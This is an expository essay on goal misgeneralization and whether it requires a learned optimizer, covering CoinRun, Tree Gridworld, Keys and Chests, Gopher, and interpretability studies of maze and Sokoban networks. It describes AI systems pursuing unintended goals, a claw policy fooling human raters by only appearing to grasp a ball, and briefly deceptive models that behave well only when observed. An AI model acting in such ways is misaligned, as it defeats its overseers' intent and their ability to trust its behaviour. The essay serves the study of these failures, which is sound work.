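To follow what the agent was learning, the researchers froze its policy at various points and measured its "affinity" for trees. An affinity of 0 means that it chops no more than a random policy would, and 1 that it chops as greedily as possible. They measured this separately for each number of trees. The run went through four phases:

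- At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees.
- As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the trees thinned out. It went on chopping when only one to three were left, and most of the copies lost all their trees. A long period of almost no reward followed.
- Eventually its affinity fell to near zero when there were one to three trees, and both the trees and the reward recovered.
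- In the end it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped eagerly from seven upwards. Most copies then had between six and nine trees.

Other runs had the same outcome. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently, so the agent had no chance to correct itself.

Shah and colleagues fit this into their framework by treating everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Just before the collapse, that experience came from a time when the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" were therefore both consistent with what it had learned. The agent's improvement then caused the scarcity in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. So we can still classify this as a failure of out-of-distribution generalization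 without a boundary between training and deployment, as long as we can divide the agent's experience into before and after. Ngo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that continued training doesn't eliminate distribution shift, because the world and the policy both keep changing. In their view, the important question is whether further training corrects the behaviour before it does unacceptable harm.

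It is less clear that the agent had the wrong *goal*. An agent that wanted the largest long-run harvest, but had never experienced a shortage, might also have cut down the last tree, believing that more would grow. A false belief about regrowth would explain its behaviour as well as a bad goal would. Shah and colleagues list "chopping trees at a given speed" as the relevant capability. The agent had that capability, but it may not have known enough to chop sustainably. Tree Gridworld is a good example of a system causing its own distribution shift, but it may not show a system competently pursuing the wrong goal.

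### Wolves, huskies and snow

If goal misgeneralization is a generalization failure, it resembles some very ordinary ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and deliberately chose the training images so that every wolf picture had snow in it. The classifier then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Researchers call the link between wolves and snow a spurious correlation, and call relying on such a cue shortcut learning.

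Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, since the intended goal was "detect wolves" and the classifier learned "detect snow". They treat several other classifiers the same way. A skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. A chest X-ray classifier was more likely to report pneumonia if the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. Another classifier was supposed to recognize criminals by their faces, but its critics suspected that it had learned to recognize smiles, because the people in the non-criminal photographs were smiling.

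These examples don't all meet Shah and colleagues' own standard. For their main experiments, they require a non-trivial task on which the system scores nearly optimally in the new setting. The wolf classifier comes close, at least on their account, because its answers depend only on the snow. But a lesion classifier that is *more likely* to answer "malignant" when a ruler is present isn't necessarily a good ruler detector. It may be using both the ruler and the lesion, which would make it a fallible tumour detector that uses one bad clue.

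Even for the wolf classifier, the word "goal" adds very little. The classifier outputs one of two labels for each image, and the rule "say wolf if there is snow" predicts that label as well as "it wants to find snow" does. An agent that heads for the corner of a maze, by contrast, has to find a different route in every new maze.

Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They see the resemblance and call both phenomena "competent misgeneralization" that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. But they say that in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, capability failures and goal failures are difficult to separate. They illustrate this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. Researchers disagree about whether these exploit defects in the classifier or real patterns that people don't use. Readers of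 *2-D Robustness* had the same difficulty with a misled image classifier. One called it a pure capability problem, while another wondered why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". Langosco and colleagues argue that the line is easier to draw in reinforcement learning, because capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward.

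Their caution seems justified. If the wolf classifier counts, goal misgeneralization doesn't require a learned optimizer, but that conclusion would depend on our choosing a broad definition. The classifier is better evidence about the mechanism, since correct but ambiguous labels were enough to make a system that does no planning rely on the wrong feature. We need other examples to settle whether such labels can also produce competent behaviour over many steps.

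### Failures without a shift

The first premise, that the policy scored well in training, concerns an average. A policy can have a high average and still behave badly in a small share of training situations, and it will then behave badly in the same share of later situations even if the distribution doesn't shift. Langosco and colleagues came close to such a case in a maze game where the agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. They first trained it with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner, and then with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large, although "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect guide even in training. This shows that a proxy can persist without fitting the training data perfectly. It doesn't show that the agent was failing in training,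 since an agent that heads for the right region may well find the cheese once it gets there.

The training data also differs from the training distribution. A network learns from a finite sample of situations, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that no finite sample can fully recover the distribution it came from. Even if the world hasn't changed, the network may later see one feature without another that always accompanied it in the sample, or encounter a striking feature for the first time. The paper predicts that such inputs will persist however large models and datasets become.

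On Shah and colleagues' account of underspecification, a shift in the distribution makes failure more likely but isn't required for it. "Generalization failure" is therefore a safer label than "out-of-distribution failure", unless "distribution" means the situations the system actually met.

Other failures occur in training itself. Ngo and colleagues mention a policy trained to grasp a ball with a claw, using feedback from people who judged its behaviour on camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. This is specification gaming, because the human feedback was wrong and the misbehaviour didn't depend on a new situation. A system that pursues the right objective by unwanted means is a little harder to classify. Suppose a robot moves a mug as instructed but scratches the table. If the reward doesn't penalize scratches, the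 designers have specified the task badly. If the reward does penalize them and the robot scratches tables throughout training, it hasn't learned the task yet. The failure involves generalization only if scratching never came up in training, perhaps because all the training tables were made of steel. The damage is the same in all three cases, and this classification covers only part of what can go wrong.

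The post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* instead classifies every failure to generalize from training to deployment as an *outer* alignment failure if the training process optimizes successfully, whether or not the system contains an optimizer. Its example is evolution, with birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. The difference seems to be that modern contraception is new, whereas masturbation was possible in the ancestral environment, so natural selection had ample opportunity to act against it. On this view, a true inner failure happens without a distribution shift, because the outer process optimized imperfectly.

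*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests sorting failures by cause, into those due mainly to incorrect training rewards and those due mainly to inductive biases. The CoinRun agent would then be an inner failure, since its rewards were correct, while the other post would classify it as an outer failure. The two posts don't disagree about what the agent does or how it came to do it. Sorting by cause has the advantage that it addresses why a policy went wrong, while "out of distribution" describes only where.

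### When the goal went wrong

Suppose every CoinRun level in the world had its coin at the right-hand end. Whether the agent would have the wrong goal depends on how we define a goal. That definition also determines in what sense a distribution shift *causes* the failure.

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. They call a goal that fits what the system does in training a "train goal", and one that fits what it does later a "test goal". "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both train goals of the CoinRun agent, but only "reach the end" is a test goal. The agent's train goals included the intended one, reaching the coin, so nothing was wrong with its goals until the coin was moved.

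On the other view, a goal is a state inside the system. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An agent like PlaNet would have the bias in its reward model from the time it learned that model. It would plan towards the right-hand end on every training level and collect the coin because it was there. Its goal would therefore already be wrong during training, and moving the coin would only reveal this.

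Part of this disagreement is verbal. Moving the coin doesn't change the trained CoinRun network, so the tendency to run past a coin in the middle of a level was already present in its parameters at the end of training. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether a specific part of the network represents the right-hand end as the thing to aim for. If one does, someone could discover the wrong goal without moving the coin.

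If a policy is transparent enough, we can sometimes find the fault before the distribution shifts. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes SYMPOL, a method that trains policies as decision trees, whose rules people can read. Its case study used a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right-hand corner. The learned rules worked on that exact grid but evidently did not capture the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. Tests with the goal and lava in other places could then check what a reader would already suspect from the rules. This is some support for the view that the fault precedes the shift. However, a rule that is too narrow is not the same as a representation of the wrong goal, and a policy can be wrong from the start without having an internal goal.

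Which view we take affects how we address the problem. If the failure consists in behaviour, the remedy is to train and test in more varied situations. Shah and colleagues recommend this, but say it is hard to do thoroughly because many features of the world stay fixed during training and designers rarely think to vary them. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. Since she always met her friends in restaurants, it learns to book restaurants, and keeps doing so when she would rather have a video call. If the fault is already inside the system, developers could also look for it directly and select models that behave well for the right reasons. That would be especially valuable for a deceptive model, which behaves well only under observation. But as *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) points out, a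 distribution shift can lead to bad behaviour without any deception.

Calling goal misgeneralization a generalization failure explains why correct feedback doesn't prevent it and why a system can pass every test that resembles its training. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the label doesn't explain why the CoinRun agent learned to go right when going for the coin would have earned the same reward. Such outcomes are still hard to predict. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, how models generalize has repeatedly surprised researchers, who base their forecasts on rules of thumb from earlier experiments.

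## Is a learned optimizer necessary?

The CoinRun agent jumps over gaps and dodges enemies on levels it has never seen, but still ends up in the wrong place. This competence might suggest that the network contains an optimizer that has the end of the level as its goal and searches for a way to get there. If a network needed an inner search to fail this competently, one without it could only break down in new situations, and every case of goal misgeneralization would involve a learned optimizer.

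### The argument from the definition of an objective

The argument for this conclusion is short:

1. A system has an objective only if it searches for options that score high on that objective.
2. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an objective other than the intended one.
3. So a system whose goal has misgeneralized must be running a search. If its designers didn't program that search, the network learned it, and the network is a learned optimizer.

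(Flight booking is already awkward for the last step, because there the designers built in the search and the assistant learned only the objective.)

The argument comes from a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues. They accept that any system, even a brick, arguably has a behavioural objective, but without a search that objective may be trivial, just a list of whatever the system does. A mesa-objective is the criterion used by a search inside the network. They expect a learned optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, because the network uses it to compute its behaviour.

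They write the relation between the two objectives as one maximization inside another. Let *B* be the training objective, *M* the mesa-objective and *θ* the network's parameters. Then

*θ*\* = the *θ* that maximizes E[*B*(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = the policy *π* that maximizes E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)]

The top line describes training, which picks parameters according to how well the resulting policy scores on *B*. The bottom line describes the network, whose policy is the best one according to *M*. *M* doesn't appear in the top line. Training therefore accepts any inner objective whose best policy does well on the training levels. (This assumes that the inner search always finds the best policy, which real networks won't manage.)

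A learned optimizer would explain competent failure well. A network that searches can work out a route through an unfamiliar maze, and if its objective is wrong, it works out a good route to the wrong thing. By contrast, we might expect reflexes tuned to the old mazes to stop working in a new one.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to prevent learned optimizers from arising. If the argument is sound, doing so would also prevent goal misgeneralization, and any network that showed the failure would contain an explicit objective that a good enough inspection could find.

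### Pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer "robustly aligned" if its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective across a wide range of situations. It is "pseudo-aligned" if the two agree on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They describe three kinds of pseudo-alignment, mostly with examples of an imaginary cleaning robot.

In proxy alignment, the robot optimizes something that was correlated with cleaning during training. It might, for example, maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Clean floors are then a side effect, and if the robot finds a way to scatter the dust again after sweeping, it will do so to sweep more. Or it might maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning floors is then a means of collecting dust, and the robot will vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead if that is quicker. More generally,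 proxy alignment requires some quantity *X* that increased both the training objective *B* and the mesa-objective *M* during training. *X* is *M* itself in the sweeping example and *B* in the vacuum example.

Approximate alignment occurs when the network can't represent the training objective exactly and learns something close to it instead. In suboptimality alignment, the system behaves well only because it is making a mistake. Suppose a robot's objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean until it learns that the dirt still exists, then stop.

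Each of these definitions presupposes a learned optimizer, but not all of the bad behaviour requires one. To scatter dust for the first time, the robot has to foresee that this will give it something to sweep. A robot with only the reflex "sweep where it is dusty" wouldn't do this. But a robot that simply vacuums anything resembling dirt would empty the plant pot without any foresight. The examples are therefore better evidence that some *ways* of pursuing a wrong goal require planning than that having a wrong goal requires it.

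### What Hubinger and colleagues leave open

Hubinger and colleagues do not claim that a learned optimizer is necessary. They say in a footnote that their real concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective. They think the assumption is reasonable, but that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". In the main text they say only that an optimizer is more likely than other systems to have a meaningful behavioural objective. They also acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", so it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

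A learned optimizer can acquire the wrong objective in several ways, and the problem they consider most pervasive is that a training environment may not contain enough information to distinguish between many different objectives. This is underspecification, applied to objectives inside a network. It can leave the robot with the wrong objective, so here too the search explains only why the robot is good at pursuing the objective it has.

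The argument is also flawed because it uses "objective" in two senses. It is plausible that only systems that search have objectives represented inside them, but the standard definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behavioural objectives, which a system can have without any search.

Redefining goal misgeneralization as the pursuit of a wrong *mesa*-objective would repair the argument, but only by including the conclusion in the definition. The new definition is also hard to recommend because the CoinRun agent, the best-known case of the failure, would no longer be an established example. Nobody running that experiment showed that the agent searches.

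### Objectives or generalization

This dispute reflects two ways of dividing up the wider problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. In an objective-focused approach, such as that of Hubinger and colleagues, designers first have to find a training objective that captures what they want, then ensure that the network's own objective matches it. In a generalization-focused approach, they first have to get good behaviour in the training situations, then ensure that the system behaves acceptably in all others. The definition used by Shah and colleagues fits the second approach, and they point out that it doesn't need the structural assumptions of the 2019 account.

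The objective-focused approach is attractive if a network has an objective that someone can find, because an engineer could then work out what that objective would lead to in a new situation without testing every situation. But if behaviour is the only evidence, we face the problem that every policy perfectly pursues some objective. If we allow for mistakes, we have to decide which of the system's odd choices are mistakes and which reflect odd preferences.

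On the generalization-focused approach, capability failures and goal failures can be two ends of a spectrum. The approach can therefore cover a network that runs on many rules of thumb. In a new environment, those rules may still work together but lead to an outcome nobody wanted. However, this approach gives less guidance about what to look for inside the network.

Both approaches count a learned optimizer with the wrong objective as a failure. The objective-focused approach can also count the network with the rules of thumb as a failure, but usually calls it a failure of "objective robustness" rather than "inner alignment". A system has objective robustness if its behavioural objective stays in line with its training, whether or not it runs an inner search. Inner alignment applies only to learned optimizers and is one way to achieve objective robustness.

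### A lander that steers towards red

A thought experiment shows what a misdirected system without any search could look like. Lunar Lander is a simple game in which an agent fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Suppose that what makes a piece of ground a landing pad is a flag on either side of it, but that in training the pad is also always red. The agent gets its reward only for landing on the pad, so the feedback is correct. Its policy might then come down to three rules:

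- If the red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, swap those two settings.
- If the red ground is directly below, fire both at 35%.

The agent later reaches a place with a blue pad and a red crater, and lands in the crater. It never compares possible actions or scores them.

Describing the agent as heading for red ground predicts its behaviour better than describing it as trying to land on the pad and mistaking the crater for one. It has located the red ground quite accurately, and none of its rules involve pads or flags. Knowing more about the terrain wouldn't change where it goes.

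The lander satisfies the definition used by Shah and colleagues if a little retraining would make it follow the flags. It is a weaker example under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, which depends on whether an agent or a device better explains the behaviour. With only three rules, the device is short enough for us to see that there is no search, but this also makes it tempting to say that there is no goal. However, these three rules would hardly land a real spacecraft. A working policy would also have to deal with speed, height and tilt. Each addition would make the list of rules longer, while "it heads for red ground" would stay the same length, so the comparison might then favour the agent.

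So a policy can, in principle, be competent and have a wrong goal without performing a search. This refutes the argument from definitions, which was about what is possible. We need experiments to show that trained networks behave this way.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key is used up and the agent gets a reward. Picking up a key earns no reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

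The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got distracted by the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent resembles the robot that sweeps for the sake of sweeping, because collecting keys led to open chests in training.

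The keys-and-chests result is a less clear-cut example of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun. An agent that picks up every key and then opens every chest still gets all the reward, only later than necessary. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the two sets of mazes may not have offered the same maximum reward. The episodes in which the agent chased the pictures are the clearest failures, because it left chests unopened.

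The network is unlikely to perform a search. It is feedforward, so information passes through its layers once, from the picture to the move. The researchers removed the recurrent parts of the original design, which would have let it carry information from one step to the next, and gave it only one frame of the game at a time. It therefore couldn't begin a plan on one move and continue it on the next. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour learned optimizers, because it gives a network more time to compute. In many mazes, an agent can find keys simply by following a wall until a key comes into view and then walking towards it.

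No route through the maze leads to the pictures, so the agent's attempts to collect them also look more like a reaction to anything key-shaped than like planning. This is only suggestive, because a planner with a poor model of the game might make the same mistake. A feedforward network with many layers could also carry out a short search within a single pass, and the experiment didn't test for that.

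In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used the same kind of memoryless network, while Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recurrent layer of 256 units and a different training algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, the outcome was the same, and their agent earned almost as much reward when they made the coin invisible. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of memory. Still, if goal misgeneralization depended on a search that memory makes easier, it would be odd for the memoryless network to show the failure so plainly.

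### Gopher asks what 6 is

The test of Gopher, the language model that responded "What's 6?" when prompted to evaluate 6 + 2, is a different kind of case because it involved no reinforcement learning and no change to the model's parameters. Gopher learned from ten worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and together they served the same role as the training levels in CoinRun.

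Shah and colleagues gave the model expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they generated 100 random prompts and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. With one or three unknowns, it usually asked for the values it needed and then answered, so it hadn't just learned to ask two questions. With no unknowns, it still asked for a value. Given 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8, and given −5 + 2, it asked for the value of 2. When the user supplied the number, it answered correctly.

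All ten examples fit both "ask about the unknowns, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". The prompt as a whole was less ambiguous, because it opened by describing a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and that gives the answer when it has all the values. So Gopher followed the pattern in the examples rather than a fairly clear description of the task.

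Someone who thinks a learned optimizer is necessary could argue that in-context learning *is* one. This is plausible, since Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. A large language model might contain a process that adjusts its internal activity to fit the examples in its prompt, much as gradient descent adjusts parameters to fit training data. If so, Gopher would be running a search that it learned in training.

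But the argument would still fail. Such a search would aim to fit the examples, and Gopher fitted them perfectly. "Ask at least one question" would be the rule the search found, just as "go right" is the rule gradient descent found in CoinRun. No inner search would be pursuing the wrong objective, because asking a needless question and then answering doesn't require a search. Gopher would contain a learned optimizer, but the failure would come from the ambiguity of the examples given to that optimizer. If in-context learning works in some simpler way, Gopher is a counterexample without further argument.

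### Objectives in pieces

The lander's rules are very simple, and a more capable system might need more powerful parts. A rover with the same overall structure could look at its surroundings, decide which of several cases applies, and then call a routine, which might prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to a place. Some of these routines search, but the rule that selects the destination picks whatever is red without searching.

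Defenders of the search-based account can reply that the rover is an ordinary optimizer whose objective varies by case. On this view, the list of cases, which programmers call a switch statement, only sets the objective, and an objective doesn't have to be smooth or uniform. If there are only a few fixed cases, someone examining the network could identify them fairly easily, and the network would still use search for most of the difficult computation.

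But we can rationalize any program in the same way. We could say a pocket calculator maximizes the probability of displaying the digits its circuits make it display. Suppose someone has to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could credit this person with a single objective that covers both outcomes, but it's simpler and more informative to say they follow the coin.

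Each side seems right about a different machine. The rover's route planner compares routes, and the rule gives it a target, so "an objective in pieces" is a fair description of the rover. The description doesn't fit the lander, because its cases lead directly to thruster settings and there is no search for them to set an objective for. Calling the lander an optimizer would mean giving up the definition that the argument for necessity depends on.

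The rover also raises the problem of locating the wrong objective. Its planner has a good objective, finding the shortest route to whatever coordinates it receives, and achieves it. The fault is in the rule that supplies the coordinates of a red crater. An engineer who examined only the search would find nothing wrong and would have to trace where the destination came from. We can also describe the rover as a whole as searching for ways to reach red ground, which makes it a misaligned learned optimizer. Both descriptions fit the same program. The rover shows that a misdirected system can contain a search that works correctly, though it isn't an example of goal misgeneralization without search.

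### A broader definition of "optimizer"

People are a difficult case for the strict definition. Hubinger and colleagues treat them as learned optimizers produced by evolution, and some human behavior fits well, such as comparing ways to pay off a debt. But people usually walk, eat and talk while considering few options or none, and it is far from clear that the brain contains an explicit objective for scoring those options. If people don't qualify, the example that made learned optimizers famous is a case of wrong goals arising without one. Even if they qualify because they sometimes deliberate, it doesn't follow that deliberation produces every human goal that conflicts with reproductive fitness.

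One response is to broaden the definition and call a trained network an optimizer whenever it is best described as pursuing a goal, whatever goes on inside it. Langosco and colleagues accept that on a sufficiently broad definition, goal misgeneralization may be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization. Goal misgeneralization would then require a learned optimizer, but we would learn nothing about the mechanism. The lander, or at least a version that can really land, would count as a learned optimizer. The claim would also lose the practical consequences that made it worth debating, since preventing networks from searching wouldn't prevent the failure and there might be no explicit objective to find.

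An intermediate definition treats an optimizer as a search that can be retargeted, so that a small change makes the same machinery pursue a different goal. Retargetability is a useful property to look for because it separates the goal from the skill. But the lander, which does no search, can also be retargeted. If we replace "red" with "blue" in its rules, it lands on the blue pad just as skilfully. It is also unclear how much of a network we can change before we have built a new mechanism instead of redirecting the old one.

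It would be better to keep the narrow definition and separate two claims that the 2019 account combines. One is that a trained system's goal can differ from the criterion that training used to select the system. The other is that the system pursues its goal through explicit search. Goal misgeneralization involves the difference between the goal and the criterion, and explicit search is one possible way to pursue the goal.

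### Two properties that can occur separately

Both of the 2022 papers deny that a learned optimizer is necessary. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization "can occur without mesa-optimization", and Shah and colleagues write that it "can occur without explicit search as well". In both papers, this conclusion follows from behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization, which a policy can satisfy without searching, and not from an examination of the networks.

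Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization. That can't be quite right on the original definition of mesa-optimization, because a learned optimizer may have the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, and add that a learned optimizer can cause trouble even when its objective is correct. For example, a system that makes predictions could improve its accuracy through self-fulfilling prophecies, which we might not want even though accuracy is the intended goal.

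The two properties can therefore occur together or separately. Few of the examples below are real, and none of the experiments behind the real ones tested for an inner search. Those examples are placed in the bottom row based on how simple the network or the behaviour is. The recurrent networks that learned optimization algorithms are real learned optimizers of a sort, but they don't show what happens when a network starts to search unprompted and acquires an objective of its own.

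| | Goal misgeneralization | No goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned optimizer** | After training in mazes where all the doors are red, an agent plans routes to red objects when the doors are blue (hypothetical) | After the same training, an agent plans routes to the blue doors (hypothetical) |
| **No learned optimizer** | The lander that steers towards red ground (hypothetical); the Keys and Chests agent (real, search unlikely but not ruled out); Gopher asking "What's 6?" (real, unless in-context learning counts as a learned optimizer) | A network that has learned the simple rules for perfect play at tic-tac-toe (hypothetical) |

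## Do trained networks search, and do the severe failures need it?

An agent that hoards keys or a language model that asks what 6 is does little harm. Someone can accept that such failures don't need a learned optimizer and still think that the dangerous ones do. A system with the wrong goal may need an inner search to cause serious damage, because it has to stay competent over many steps, in situations unlike its training, and perhaps while people are trying to stop it.

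This weaker claim is tentative, but the lander and the Gopher result don't refute it. If it is right, the severity of future failures depends partly on whether training produces networks that search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected such networks mainly among systems more advanced than those of the time.

### Why training might favour search

Their main argument concerns varied environments. They measure "optimization power" in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Gradient descent can supply them during training by tuning the network's automatic responses, or the network can supply them by searching when it runs.

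Suppose that training supplies *P* bits in total, and that the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let *x* be the number of bits the network contributes by searching when it meets a situation, and *f*(*x*) the number of bits of training it takes to build a network that can do this. Training has to divide what is left over among all *N* situations, so each one gets

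(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the argument assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest. Say that every bit of search costs 100 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, those 100 bits would be worth 10 bits per situation if they went into tuning instead, so search is a waste. With 10,000 kinds they would be worth only a hundredth of a bit each, and search wins easily.

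Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs its own policy. CoinRun had 100,000 training levels, but "jump when there is a gap ahead" works in all of them, so for that rule *N* is closer to 1. The formula therefore predicts search only where situations share little that a reflex could use, not wherever there are many levels. Hubinger and colleagues give board games such as chess and Go as examples. In 2019, the best programs for those games used a search that programmers had written by hand.

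A second argument is that search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. A network could get through one long maze by storing every turn, but storing a general method for finding paths would take much less information. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce a network that can solve any maze even though it was trained on only one.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that trained networks search. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each improve the score, so it reaches a search algorithm only if the half-built versions are already useful, and they may not be. A penalty on running time would also favour rules worked out in advance over search. And developers usually use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which led Hubinger and colleagues to expect that many networks of the time would be collections of highly tuned heuristics.

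### The argument from a fixed compute budget

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the second argument. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. When running time doesn't matter, the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some kind of search. The essay's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order, and is very easy to write but extremely slow.

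A neural network works under the opposite conditions. It has plenty of parameters but a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training favors the best approximate answer within those limits. A search would use steps and memory that could have gone into a better policy, and its shorter description would help little.

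This is a good reply to the argument from compactness, but it has limits, most of which the essay states itself. In a domain with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, there may be no shortcut that beats searching. The essay also defines search narrowly, as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, so its argument doesn't rule out *control*. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without evaluating alternatives. A network could do a far more sophisticated version of this, steering towards an outcome it represents internally. If it represented the wrong outcome, it would have an explicit wrong goal without searching.

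Readers of the essay disputed its definition of search. One reader's definition covered anything that takes an objective from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. By that definition, people are searching even when they consider only a few dozen options and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, which the essay's author calls "not very search-like". The broad definition better fits the worry about robust capabilities, because a system with such capabilities is dangerous for its ability to solve many kinds of problem. But the budget argument was not about general problem solving, so it gives less reassurance than the essay's title suggests.

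The essay also quotes a prediction by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He thought we could probably rule out that training produces many separate computations, each active in certain situations and steering towards something that had correlated with reward, because an explicit search with a simple objective would be much more compact. Testing this prediction requires looking inside a network.

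### A maze network with several goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that misgeneralizes. The network was trained in a version of Langosco and colleagues' cheese experiment where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right-hand 5 by 5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (layers that process a picture patch by patch). When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right-hand corner.

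The researchers took about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps between them. A system that compared routes would depend on the number of steps, so an effect of straight-line distance looks more like attraction to cheese that is nearby in the picture.

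A single objective might still explain part of this. An agent that valued both the corner and the cheese, and valued later rewards less, would also prefer the cheese when it was close. It is harder to explain why such an agent's choices would depend on straight-line distances that ignore walls.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels had high values wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. When they changed only one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, setting a value in one channel to +5.5, the network often moved to the corresponding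 part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

Editing the channels gave the researchers only partial control over where the network went. Squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner were harder to target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score for how readily the network walked to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

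Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, which may be too strong. The channels could just represent where the cheese is, in which case an edit gives the network a false belief without changing its goal. In their own experiments, subtracting a "cheese vector" (the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze) often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this reading. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. Here the form is a high number at one place on a grid, but the number could mean "the cheese is here" or "go here".

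The study found something close to an explicit goal in a network that misgeneralized, but it didn't test for search. Its behavioural results count somewhat against Wentworth's prediction, because the network was pulled both towards nearby cheese and towards the corner, which is much like the spread of computations he expected to rule out. The results were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions, but all the networks are small by current standards and learned a single game.

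### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that goes through its layers three times before each move. The network had no built-in planning method or model of the game. The researchers would say that it planned only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

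For the first requirement, they trained small probes on the network's activity at each square of the board. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions were far better than those of probes given only the board. Together, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The evidence for evaluation is more qualitative. The researchers watched several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, its plans became more accurate.

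To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then edited its activity to insert a plan for the long route, using either the directions that the probes had learned or random ones of similar size. The percentages below show how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

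| Layer edited | Agent's route, learned directions | Agent's route, random | Box's route, learned directions | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
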